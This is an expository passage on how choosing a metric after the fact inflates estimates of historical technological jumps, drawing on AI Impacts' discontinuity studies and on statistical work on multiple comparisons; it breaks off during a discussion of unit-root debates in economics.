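# Choosing the metric after the breakthrough: researcher degrees of freedom in finding technological jumps

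## What counts as a technological jump, and what is wrong with choosing the metric afterwards?

A technological jump is an advance far larger than earlier progress suggested. Researchers who look for jumps in history pick a quantity, such as the range of aircraft or the height of buildings, collect its record values over the years, and measure how far a new record exceeds the value extrapolated from the earlier trend. Almost any technology offers many such quantities. Researchers can rate a battery by the energy it holds per kilogram, per litre or per dollar, or by how often it recharges before it fails, and a new battery may improve greatly on one of these measures but not on the others. They usually pick the quantity long after the invention became famous, when they already know what it was good at. That knowledge makes it easier to choose a quantity that shows a jump or, if they would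 rather not find one, a quantity that hides it.

### Measuring a jump in years

A *metric* is a quantity that tracks a technology's progress, such as watt-hours per kilogram. A *trend* is one metric's values over time, usually the record values, together with the line or curve that a researcher fits to them. A *jump* is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted; much of the literature calls this a "discontinuity".

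How far is "far"? AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the working rules of a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, gives the answer in years. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, and the old trend would have needed 100 years to produce it. Only five years went by, so the jump has a size of 95 years. For a straight-line trend the rule is:

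size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate of progress − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction at the end, if a metric stalls for a century and then makes up exactly the lost ground in one step, the step's size is zero years and it doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and classes those of at least a hundred as large, so the earlier example falls just short of large. A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. A point well above a sparse or erratic series fails that test because nobody could have confidently said where the series was heading.

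The metric is the biggest choice in such a calculation, but the yearly rate is also a matter of judgement. The researcher decides where the relevant stretch of history begins and whether progress along it was linear or exponential. If the researcher reads the trend at 600 units as growing by a third of one percent a year, the same leap to 800 shrinks to about 81 years. If the researcher starts from an earlier, slower period that averages 1 unit a year, the leap grows to 195 years and counts as large.

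People count past technological jumps mostly because they worry about the future. If AI reaches human-level ability through one abrupt advance, power may shift further and with less warning than if it arrives by small steps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore set out to learn how often other technologies had jumped, to get a baseline for AI that more specific evidence could raise or lower. That baseline is a frequency, so its accuracy depends on the rule for deciding what to count.

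### The target and the bullet holes

Statisticians have long known that someone who runs many tests is likely to get at least one striking result by luck, a problem called *multiple comparisons*. The standard measure of luck in much of science is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. But as Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Preregistration Revolution*, such a value means something very different when it comes from one of 20, 200 or 2,000 tests than when it comes from the only test anyone ran, so readers need to know how many tests were run to interpret it.

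*The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* (2010) retells the story behind the best-known name for the problem with choosing a metric afterwards. A man fires at the side of a barn, then draws a circle around the place where most of the bullets went in. The cluster is real, but the circle is worthless as evidence of marksmanship because he would have drawn it wherever the bullets had landed.

Health departments face the sharpshooter problem whenever a neighbourhood reports a cluster of cancer cases. In *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster*, Coory, Wills and Barnett (2009) analyse one in the Illawarra area of Australia, which had 12 cases of leukaemia when the general rate would have produced about 3.5. Taken alone, the excess has a p-value of 0.00056, which looks decisive. But other places might have reported a cluster too. If we compare Illawarra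 with the 50 or so Australian cities that have a factory producing benzene, a chemical linked to leukaemia, the adjusted p-value is 0.028, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. If we compare it with all 647 local government areas, the adjusted p-value is 0.304 and the excess looks like ordinary luck. Perhaps we should also allow for other cancers and other periods. Coory and colleagues speak of "silent" multiple comparisons, whose number we can only guess. The conclusion that something unusual caused the 12 cases therefore depends on which number we pick.

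The historian of technology is in the same position, and arguably a worse one, because unlike local government areas, the metrics on which an invention might have jumped do not appear on any list.

### Why nobody has to cheat

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions about data, measures and analysis that researchers have to make, often after seeing some results. They were careful not to accuse researchers of wrongdoing. To show how these decisions can produce a false positive, they had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. Using real students, real answers and genuine statistics, they found that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040).

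Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to two ordinary causes, uncertainty about the right choice and the desire for a result. In about 30 articles, they found that psychologists' cut-offs for discarding a reaction time as too fast ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one helps. In their simulations, being free to choose between two related outcome measures, or to average them, was enough alone to nearly double the rate of false positives.

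Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that letting the data guide the choice of analysis is a problem even when the researcher runs only one. They write a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices behind the test: which cases to exclude, which variable to examine, which groups to compare. A researcher who fixes φ in advance can interpret the p-value in the usual way. A researcher who "fishes" computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best result. A third researcher computes only one test but chooses φ after seeing the data, so the procedure is really T(y; φ(y)). Different data would have led this researcher to a different test, and that result might also have been significant.

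Their clearest example is a study in which the psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The pair insisted that they had tested one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy could also have chosen different days. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all the others, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Researchers don't feel that they are making such decisions, because they see only one data set.

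For technological jumps, y is the breakthrough and φ is the metric. Suppose a new battery turns out to be remarkably light for the energy it holds. A historian who wants to know whether it was a jump would naturally choose watt-hours per kilogram, because everybody remembers the battery for its lightness. If it had been remarkably cheap, watt-hours per dollar would have seemed just as natural, and if it had been remarkably small, watt-hours per litre. The historian would find a jump in all three cases, even though each analysis used only one metric, one trend and one calculation.

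Hindsight makes it harder to notice that the metric was a choice. Nosek and colleagues describe a medical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees one improve, and concludes that this was the relevant one all along. The prediction that a technology will "revolutionise the industry" is similarly vague. Gelman and Loken take a respectable argument for choosing the measure that moved from the political scientist Macartan Humphreys and two co-authors. Among several reasonable measures, the one that gives a significant result may well be the least noisy. Even if it is, the researcher can still go wrong by drawing conclusions from that measure alone. The argument is, if anything, stronger for technologies, because the metric that jumped is quite likely the one the inventors were working on.

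Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with a researcher who admits that other data would have led to a different paper but says "we found what we found." They agree that a paper should report what turned up. In their view, though, the researcher can no longer claim that so extreme a result would have appeared by chance less than 5% of the time.

### Searching, inventing and leaving out

A *post hoc metric* is one that someone defined or chose after learning of the breakthrough it measures. The term covers several practices that cause different problems.

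One way to choose a metric afterwards is to search through metrics that already exist. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes such a search for penicillin, which the team at AI Impacts expected to have caused a jump in something. They looked at syphilis cases in the United States, deaths from syphilis, the effectiveness of treatment, and its overall burden on the patient, including how unpleasant it was. They found no clear jump in any of these and published that result. A search like this raises the chance of finding a jump somewhere, but it leaves a record, so readers can compare how many metrics showed a jump with how many didn't.

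When a metric is invented to fit a known event, there are no misses to compare the hit with. AI Impacts gives the example of the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to Katja Grace's street, over the period in which her household discovered that the store sold the cheapest seltzer. The rate is bound to jump because she built the metric around the jump. A less contrived kind of metric copies a jump that is already known. If explosive power per gram shot up, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb probably did too, and one event would be counted as two jumps. The group avoided both kinds of metric, and Grace prefers counting events to counting trends because anyone can define as many similar trends as they like. But there is no sharp line between these metrics and legitimate ones. A truly new capability often gives people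 their first reason to record some quantity, so a metric that nobody had thought of before the event may still be sensible.

A researcher can also measure several outcomes and report only the ones that jumped, which takes no search or ingenuity. Evidence from experimental science gives some idea of how common this is. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of studies whose plans were public, so the published papers could be checked against them. Seventy percent of the papers failed to report at least one outcome variable. They included 96% of the consistently significant findings but left out 65% of the null ones. Simmons and colleagues propose requiring authors to list every variable they collected, which is a simple remedy for omission. It would do little about an invented metric, because its author could truthfully list it as the only one.

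### A true jump and a biased inference

Before 1858, a letter from New York took more than a week to reach London, even on the fastest ships. Then came the first transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the cable's effect by the speed of a 140-character message and finds a jump of 2,085 years. Nobody tracked that metric in 1858, and 140 characters is the old length limit of a Twitter post. But the cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, and at that pace 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days. Grace observes that a ship would have been quicker for anything longer, so the cable may have brought no progress for long messages.

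The metric is post hoc by any standard, but the jump is real, because short messages did begin to cross the ocean in hours. By contrast, a pattern that forking paths produced in the psychology of shirt colours may well vanish in the next sample, though Gelman and Loken do not call such claims false, only weaker than their authors suppose. A jump in a post hoc metric is usually real, and the exceptions come from bad records. Two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it lacks data on earlier gins. Better data would correct such errors but would not remove the bias that comes from choosing the metric afterwards, because that bias lies in what people infer from the jump.

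Some inferences remain valid even when the metric is chosen afterwards. For example, a single sound counterexample refutes the claim that a technology can never gain a century of progress at once, regardless of how the counterexample was found.

Choosing the metric afterwards can inflate estimates of how common jumps are. Suppose ten inventions each have five reasonable metrics, and each invention jumped on exactly one of them. A researcher who picks each metric afterwards, based on what the invention was famous for, can report ten jumps in ten trends, while one who picks the metrics at random should expect two. Both researchers' measurements are correct, but a forecaster who uses the first figure as the base rate for a new technology, on a metric fixed before the outcome is known, will expect jumps five times too often. AI Impacts acknowledges that its own cases are probably skewed heavily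 towards large jumps, because it went looking for them.

The other doubtful inference is that a jump in one metric is a jump in the technology as a whole. A working cable was a huge gain for a cotton merchant in Liverpool who wanted the morning's price in New York, but it did nothing for a publisher waiting for the manuscript of an American novel. The 2,085 years apply only to the merchant's metric. Any single metric is partial in this way, even one chosen at random. But a random choice would sometimes have picked the publisher's metric, whereas a researcher who starts from the fame of the telegraph will pick the merchant's nearly every time.

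## In how many ways can one technology be measured?

The cotton merchant and the publisher differ only over how long a message should be. Anyone who measures a technology makes at least six such decisions: what to count, what to divide it by, which objects to include, where the earlier trend begins, what shape that trend has, and how far above it a new value must lie to count as a jump. Each decision has several defensible options, which multiply into many possible ways to measure the same technology.

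### What to count

A cotton gin pulls the seeds out of raw cotton so that mills can use the fibre. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is the famous one, and anyone looking for jumps would want to check it. But on what? AI Impacts lists eight quantities that a new gin might be expected to improve:

- the cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
- the cotton its users gin per day
- the cotton they gin per worker per day
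- that same output, adjusted for the quality of both the cotton and the worker
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of workers injured by ginning
- how common gins are
- the value of cotton

Output per worker measures how the machine performs in use, injuries are a side effect, and the value of cotton depends on the whole economy. It isn't obvious whether progress should raise or lower that value.

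The list contains three ways to express output (weight, quality-adjusted weight and market value), four things to divide output by (time, workers, quality-adjusted workers and money) and two settings (the laboratory and everyday use). Combining one from each group gives 24 possible metrics, not counting injuries or the spread of gins.

Even these descriptions are too loose to measure anything, because they don't specify where the figures come from. AI Impacts suggests that a full definition would have to add something like "according to a source that we can find online within a day". The choice of source matters a good deal for Whitney, because there are two very high productivity claims for his original machine, and AI Impacts believes neither. The last record before modern times that it finds credible is for an improved version from two years later. On that reading, AI Impacts estimates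 that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds ginned per person per day. A researcher who trusted the high claims would presumably find a larger jump. AI Impacts doubts that there was a large jump in cost relative to the value of the cotton, but allows that there may have been a moderate one.

### What to divide by

Most performance measures divide something people want by something they must give up to get it. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) track energy storage from 1884 to 2005 with three such measures. They use watt-hours per litre because space is limited in nearly every device, watt-hours per kilogram because anything that moves has to carry its battery, and watt-hours per dollar to account for cost. They find steady progress on all three, without jumps, at similar average annual rates of 3.7% per litre, 2.8%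 per kilogram and 3.1% per dollar.

Which battery leads, however, depends on whether energy stored is divided by mass, volume or cost. By 2005, the last year in Koh and Magee's data, lithium batteries stored far more energy per unit of mass and volume than lead-acid batteries, a design from 1859. But no other battery had ever stored more energy per dollar than lead-acid, and Koh and Magee saw no consistent trend suggesting that one would. A historian could therefore use the same paper to conclude that lithium had improved energy storage a great deal or not yet at all.

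That answer has since changed, at least for large installations. *DOE offers an energy storage strategy publishes detailed technology cost estimates* (2020), a pv magazine article, describes a US government assessment from that year. It estimated the cost of a complete ten-hour, 100-megawatt system at $356 per kilowatt-hour with either lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate, one of the cheaper lithium types. Babinec (2023), in *Technology Strategy Assessment*, a report for the US Department of Energy, gives $219 per kilowatt-hour for the storage block of a lead-acid system in 2021, excluding power equipment and construction, and projects $206 for 2030. Lithium now costs far less. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found an average price of $89 for lithium racks in stationary storage, even after a 23% rise during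 the year. An engineering estimate and a market price are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that lead-acid is very probably no longer the cheaper option for grid storage.

*Techno-Economic Pathways to Low-Cost Lead Batteries for Grid Energy Storage* (Ma and Wu, 2026) still lists a relatively low capital cost among the attractions of lead-acid, but its own metric divides a storage system's lifetime cost by the electricity it delivers, with both discounted to present value. On that metric, a battery that wears out quickly looks expensive even if it cost little to buy. Babinec gives lead-acid a life of 1,370 charging cycles, which is less than four years of daily use. Wevolver's *Lead-Acid Batteries vs Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) cites a finding by Ma and Wu's laboratory that the annualized cost of lead-acid storage can be far higher than that of lithium iron phosphate. The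 result depends on how the battery is assumed to be used, because lead-acid batteries last much longer if they are drained less deeply, and an owner who keeps one for rare power cuts may never use up its cycles.

Even a "per dollar" metric depends on which year's dollars it uses. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) gave the average pack price for that year. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) compared the new average with a 2025 figure of $111, presumably the $108 restated in 2026 dollars. The increase is 5% from the restated price and 8% from the original.

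Nor does a researcher have to settle for one divisor. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, object that price per kilowatt-hour leaves out much of what buyers of lithium cells were paying for. A cheap battery the size of a suitcase is no use in a telephone. They therefore define the service a cell provides as its energy capacity multiplied by its energy density in watt-hours per litre, with an exponent on each to express how much it matters:

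price per service = price of the cell ÷ (energy capacity^h₁ × energy density^h₂)

With h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the formula gives the ordinary price per kilowatt-hour, which fell by 13.1% a year between 1992 and 2016 after inflation. Ziegler and Trancik set both exponents to one, which makes the yearly fall 17.1%. They acknowledge that any choice of exponents is arbitrary without detailed surveys of buyers, and treat one as a sensible place to start. Someone who designs hearing aids might set h₂ to two, which would make the yearly fall about 21%, while someone who stores solar power in a field might leave it at zero. Since h₂ can take any value in between, this formula alone gives infinitely many metrics from two columns of data.

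The name of a metric does not reliably identify what is being measured, either. Ziegler and Trancik use "energy density" for watt-hours per litre and "specific energy" for watt-hours per kilogram. Koh and Magee use "energy storage density" for the measure per kilogram and "stored specific energy" for the measure per litre. A researcher who promised only to study "energy density" could still choose either measure.

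### Which objects qualify

The Eiffel Tower rose to about 300 metres in 1889, when the record holder was the Washington Monument at 169 metres. The size of the jump depends on which structures count as part of the earlier trend. AI Impacts used four lists: the tallest structures ever built, the tallest freestanding structures (those not supported by cables), the tallest freestanding structures still standing at the time, and the tallest buildings. The table shows some of the results in years. A dash means that the structure made no jump of more than ten years on that list or does not belong on it.

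| | Tallest structure ever | Tallest freestanding structure ever | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | Tallest building ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen Cathedral (1876) | – | – | over 100 | – |
| Washington Monument (1884) | over 100 | over 100 | – | – |
| Eiffel Tower (1889) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 54 | – |
| Singer Building (1908) | – | – | – | over 300 |
| Empire State Building (1931) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
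| KVLY television mast (1963) | 20 | – | – | – |
| Burj Khalifa (2009) | – | about 30 | about 30 | 90 |

The Eiffel Tower was 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing. The all-time record had risen little since the pyramids. The tower raised it by 131 metres, so a jump of 10,000 years implies that the record had been rising by about a centimetre a year. The record for standing structures drops whenever the tallest one collapses or burns. Rouen Cathedral could hold this record without ever matching the all-time one because taller buildings had gone. Builders were regaining lost height in the 1870s, so the standing record was rising by something like two metres a year just before the Eiffel Tower, and the tower stood out far less.

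Both lists are sensible. Someone studying what humans have been able to build would use the all-time records, while a traveller in 1889 would have cared about what was there to see. The Singer Building shows the effect of a narrower category. It didn't set a record among structures, because the Eiffel Tower was already much taller. But the Eiffel Tower doesn't count as a building, since it has no floors of offices, and among buildings the Singer was more than 300 years ahead.

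Batteries raise the same problem. Ziegler and Trancik's 13% a year applies to lithium-ion cells. Koh and Magee's 3.1% for energy per dollar covers batteries of every kind, and Ziegler and Trancik suspect that it is so low because most of the cost data came from lead-acid batteries. Researchers must also choose between measuring the best cell and the typical one. For energy density, Ziegler and Trancik follow the cell at the 98th percentile each year. They rejected the yearly maximum because it gives too much weight to single data points, and they could not calculate a proper average because they lacked market shares. Their prices are averages, so the composite combines the price of a typical cell with the density of an excellent one and may not describe any battery that anyone bought. Prices also vary by region. Joule Post reports that the average lithium pack in 2026 cost $88 per kilowatt-hour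 in China and $145 in North America, so a history of the cheapest market would differ from a history of the world average.

### Where the trend begins and what shape it has

After choosing a metric, the researcher still has to estimate what progress would have looked like without the breakthrough, and Ziegler and Trancik show how much depends on the choice of years. Analysts often summarise a technology's progress by its *learning rate*, the percentage by which its price falls each time cumulative production doubles. Published learning rates for lithium-ion cells range from 14% to 30%. Ziegler and Trancik took a single price series and a single production series and calculated the rate for every period of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016, about 200 periods in all. In the version that uses only cylindrical-cell prices, the results cover almost the whole published range. Some of the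 disagreement among experts may therefore come simply from their choice of start and end years.

AI Impacts has working rules that limit this freedom. It calculates the past rate from the first and last points of the chosen period, without fitting a line through the points between them. If progress suddenly speeds up, it keeps the old trend for the first surprising record and the next, and starts a new trend only at the third point. If it knows only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, it dates the advance to 2015, which can make the jump up to five years smaller. These conventions are reasonable, but a researcher still has to judge when progress has entered a new phase, and other conventions could be just as reasonable.

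The land speed record shows how much that judgement can matter. When AI Impacts treats all the records as one straight-line trend, it finds no jump of more than ten years. When it divides them into several straight lines, it finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Jet-propelled cars made the earliest two, though the first jet-propelled car made neither. Just before jet-propelled cars transformed the record, it had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year. If a car had then beaten the record by 25 miles per hour after one year, it would have been nearly 13 years ahead of that recent trend, but less than three years ahead of a line through the whole history that rose by 7 miles per hour a year. A researcher might choose the short line because it describes what people at the time had come to expect, or the long one because a few slow years may be a lull.

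Researchers also have to choose whether to treat the trend as linear or exponential. Koh and Magee plot their batteries on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line, and see continuous improvement since the nineteenth century. On an ordinary scale, all the progress seems to have come since about 1970. They found that an exponential accounts for 94% of the variation in energy per kilogram, compared with 67% for a straight line.

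Fitting a straight line to such data can produce spurious jumps. Suppose a metric grows by exactly 3.7% a year, Koh and Magee's rate for energy per litre, and a historian records it every ten years. After a century it has reached 38 times its starting value, so a straight line from the first record to the latest rises by about 0.37 starting values a year. Over the next decade the metric gains another 16.6 starting values. At the line's rate that would take 45 years rather than ten, so the historian reports a 35-year jump even though the growth rate never changed. AI Impacts guards against this by treating doubtful cases as exponential. It doesn't usually look for better-fitting curves beyond linear and exponential ones, although for the Royal Navy's largest ships it found that a hyperbola leaves no jump of more than ten years.

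Changing the scale of the metric also changes the trend's shape. To judge AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, AI Impacts used the share of images labelled wrongly, then the logarithm of that share, then its inverse. A fall in errors from 4% to 2% is small in percentage points, but it doubles the inverse. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend on all three scales, so the choice made no difference here.

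### How far is far enough?

The last decision is the threshold for a large jump. Across its 38 trends, AI Impacts counts 88 jumps of at least ten years and 39 of at least a hundred. Only 14 of the 39 also depart clearly from an established trend. Ten and a hundred are round numbers that don't come from any theory. The Burj Khalifa, 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings, would count as a large jump if the threshold were slightly lower.

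A complete set of these choices is a *specification*. With three options for each of the six decisions, a researcher has 729 possible specifications. Many will give almost the same result, but some will give a different one, as the Eiffel Tower example shows.

The unit in which AI Impacts measures jumps also has a bias of its own, which no choice of threshold removes: a slow metric needs far less improvement to register a jump than a fast one. If a metric grows by a fraction g each year, a new record that arrives t years after the last one and is S years ahead of the trend must multiply the old value by

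(1 + g)^(S + t)

When the new record follows almost at once, t is close to zero and the required improvement is as follows.

| Growth per year | For a ten-year jump | For a hundred-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times the old value | 2.7 times |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 19 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | about 14,000 times |
| 40% | 29 times | about 400 trillion times |

Real technologies span most of this range. Koh and Magee's rates run from about 3% a year for stored energy per kilogram to 37% a year for calculations per second. A battery that stored a third more energy per kilogram than the previous best would be about ten years ahead of its trend, but a computer would have to be more than twenty times as fast as the previous best to be that far ahead. A hundred-year jump is practically impossible for computers.

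Some metrics for a technology improve faster than others, so a researcher can change the size of a jump by measuring the same breakthrough differently. Suppose a new battery stores energy at half the last recorded price and is no more compact than before. At the 3.1% yearly improvement that Koh and Magee found for batteries in general, halving the price represents 22 years of progress. At Ziegler and Trancik's 13% for lithium-ion cells, it represents five years, and counting energy density as part of the service reduces that to less than four. Only the first figure passes the ten-year threshold.

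There is still a good argument for counting in years, because people who worry about sudden change want to know how much warning they will get. A technology that arrives ten years early gives them ten fewer years to prepare, whether its metric had been improving quickly or slowly. But the number of years is a poor guide to how much better the technology became. The Eiffel Tower counts as a 10,000-year jump, though it was less than twice as tall as the last record holder. Calculations per second improve by that factor in less than two years at the pace Koh and Magee found for computing.

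## How much does a free choice of metric raise the chance of finding a jump?

AI Impacts thought of eight metrics that a new cotton gin might improve. Suppose that gins improved smoothly, and that each metric had a one in ten chance of showing a jump anyway, because of one exceptional machine or a gap in the records. A historian who chose one metric before looking at the data would find a jump 10% of the time, while one who looked at all eight and reported the most dramatic would find a jump more often. The increase depends on how many metrics there are and how closely they move together.

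### Independent metrics

Call the chance of a jump on any one metric p, so the chance of no jump on it is 1 − p. If there are k metrics, and a jump on one makes a jump on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that none of them jumps is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case there is at least one jump, so

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, the chance of finding a jump is 27% for 3 metrics, 57% for 8 and 88% for 20. The historian who can choose among the gin's eight quantities is nearly six times as likely to report a jump as the one who can't, although both are studying the same smooth history. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the pattern is similar for any small p.

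### Metrics that move together

Real metrics are rarely independent. A gin that cleans more cotton per minute will usually also clean more per worker per day, so adding the second metric raises the chance of finding a jump by less than adding an independent one would. If all eight metrics always moved together, choosing among them would not raise the chance.

Geneticists have the same problem when they test thousands of neighbouring DNA variants for a link with a disease, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. They therefore estimate an *effective number* of tests, meaning the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of a striking result. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out several ways to do this. The simplest, often called Nyholt's formula, is

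effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k)

The λ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the tests. There are k of them, they add up to k, and each measures how much of the total variation lies along one independent direction. If the tests are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, their variance is zero, and the effective number is k. If the tests all move in step, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are zero. Their variance is then k, and the effective number is 1. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the variance works out at kr², which leaves

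effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − r²)

For eight metrics with a correlation of 0.8, that is 1 + 7 × 0.36, or about 3.5. Using 3.5 in place of k lowers the chance of at least one jump from 57% to about 31%. A free choice still roughly triples the chance of finding a jump, even among metrics this similar.

The formula is an approximation, and it can be poor for long lists of similar metrics. Escott-Price and Schmidt (2008), in *On multiple-testing correction in genome-wide association studies*, show that the effective number varies with the threshold for a striking result, and that formulas which ignore this give widely overestimated results. If the metrics' departures from their trends follow a joint normal distribution, the several-variable version of the bell curve, the exact chance for the eight metrics is about 24%, compared with 31% from the formula. For 20 such metrics, the exact chance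 is 31%, but the formula gives 56%. The formula adds 0.36 to the effective number for each new metric, although the twentieth similar metric actually adds much less than the second.

The formula underestimates the chance of a jump when metrics trade off against each other, as they often do in engineering. Because it squares r, it treats a strong negative correlation just like a strong positive one. That suits geneticists, who usually care about departures in either direction, but a technological jump only counts if it is an improvement. Suppose that a battery that is unexpectedly light is always unexpectedly expensive to the same degree, and one that is unexpectedly heavy is just as unexpectedly cheap. The formula then treats weight and price as a single metric with a 10% chance of a jump. The actual chance of a jump on one or the other is 20%, which is more than the 19% for two independent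 metrics.

It is also hard to estimate r. The relevant correlation is between the metrics' surprises, not their levels, because any two quantities that rise for a century are strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. And a correlation from ordinary years may not hold for a breakthrough. Energy per kilogram, per litre and per dollar all improved at about 3% a year over the long run, but a new battery chemistry can still greatly improve one without changing the others. The 0.8 is therefore a guess. For eight metrics that tend to move together, the safest statement is that the chance is between 10% and 57%.

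### How much evidence is left

The easier it is to find a jump, the weaker the evidence it provides that technology is jumpy rather than smooth. Suppose a metric has a 30% chance of a jump in a jumpy world and a 10% chance in a smooth one. A jump on a metric chosen beforehand is then three times as likely in the jumpy world. Learning only that at least one of several metrics jumped is much weaker evidence.

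| Independent metrics available | Chance of at least one jump in a smooth world | Chance in a jumpy world | Odds in favour of the jumpy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 8 | 57% | 94% | 1.65 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% | 1.14 to 1 |

Someone who began with no opinion either way should be 75% confident in the jumpy world after finding a jump with the single metric, 62% after finding one among the eight, and 53% after finding one among the twenty. In the last case they have learned almost nothing, because a search of that many metrics would nearly always find a jump.

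Most of the loss of evidence comes from hearing only about the success. If the historian reports all eight results, each jump multiplies the odds of a jumpy world by 3 (30% divided by 10%) and each failure to jump multiplies them by 7/9 (70% divided by 90%). One jump and seven failures then give 3 × (7/9)^7, or about 0.5, so the evidence favours the smooth world by nearly 2 to 1. Three jumps out of eight would favour the jumpy world by almost 8 to 1, and none would favour the smooth one by more than 7 to 1. If the gin jumped on one metric of eight, a reader who learns only that it jumped will therefore become more confident in the jumpy world when the full results should make them less confident. Correlation between the metrics makes all these figures less extreme.

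### Why inventing a metric is worse

A list of existing metrics limits k, the number of metrics a historian can try, but a historian who can invent new ones has no such limit. With p = 0.1, the chance of finding at least one jump reaches 95% with 29 independent metrics and 99% with 44. As k grows, this chance approaches certainty whether the world is smooth or jumpy, so the odds between the two approach 1 to 1.

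Some new metrics barely raise the chance of finding a jump, though, because they reuse the same data. The infinitely many versions of Ziegler and Trancik's price per service all blend the same two columns, price and energy density. If the surprises in the two columns are independent and normally distributed, someone who can pick either column has a 19% chance of finding a jump, and someone who can pick any blend has a 21% chance. Allowing any exponent therefore raises the chance by about a quarter as much as adding one independent metric would.

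The dangerous invented metrics are those that add new facts about the event, such as a particular street, fortnight or message length. Katja Grace's example, the rate of seltzer deliveries to her own street, would have jumped whether deliveries in general were smooth or jumpy, so the jump has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 to 1 between the two. Correcting for the number of metrics cannot fix this.

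### Four small choices in psychology

The figures so far come from formulas, but Simmons and colleagues estimated the effect of analytic freedom by simulating experiments. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers, with 20 observations in each of two groups and no real difference between them. A test without analytic freedom, run at the 5% level, should therefore find a difference 5% of the time. They then gave an imaginary researcher four common freedoms, one at a time and in combination.

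| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, or average them | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The top row most closely resembles a choice of metric. Nyholt's formula does quite well on it, predicting 9.0% for the two measures and their average.

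None of the four freedoms looks alarming alone. If they caused errors independently, together they would produce a false positive about 36% of the time. The simulated rate is much higher, at 60.7%, because the options multiply. The researcher can combine each of three outcomes with either sample size, any of three treatments of gender and any of four comparisons, which makes 72 possible analyses. These overlap heavily, but they still produce a false positive as often as about 18 independent tests would. The options in the six decisions behind any measurement of a technological jump multiply in the same way.

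A stricter threshold only partly offsets these freedoms. At the 1% level, all four together produced false positives 21.5% of the time, down from 60.7% at the 5% level. But that is more than 21 times the nominal rate, compared with 12 times at the 5% level. The same should hold for jumps. If researchers counted only jumps so large that p fell to 0.01, eight independent metrics would still give a 7.7% chance of finding at least one, nearly eight times the chance with one metric.

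The simulation shows the effect of using all of these freedoms, but not how often researchers do so. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. They suspect the simulation's figures are too low because it left out many other freedoms, including a choice among more than two outcome measures.

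### The dispute over 1929 and 1973

A dispute among economists comes closer to the problem of jumps, because it concerned breaks in trends and events that everybody already knew about. Economists disagreed about whether a shock such as a recession changes an economy's path permanently or the economy eventually returns to its old trend. A series that never returns to its old trend has a *unit root*. Byrne and Perman (2006) recount in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* that Nelson and Plosser examined 14 long American series in 1982, including output, prices and unemployment, and concluded that 13 of them had a unit root.

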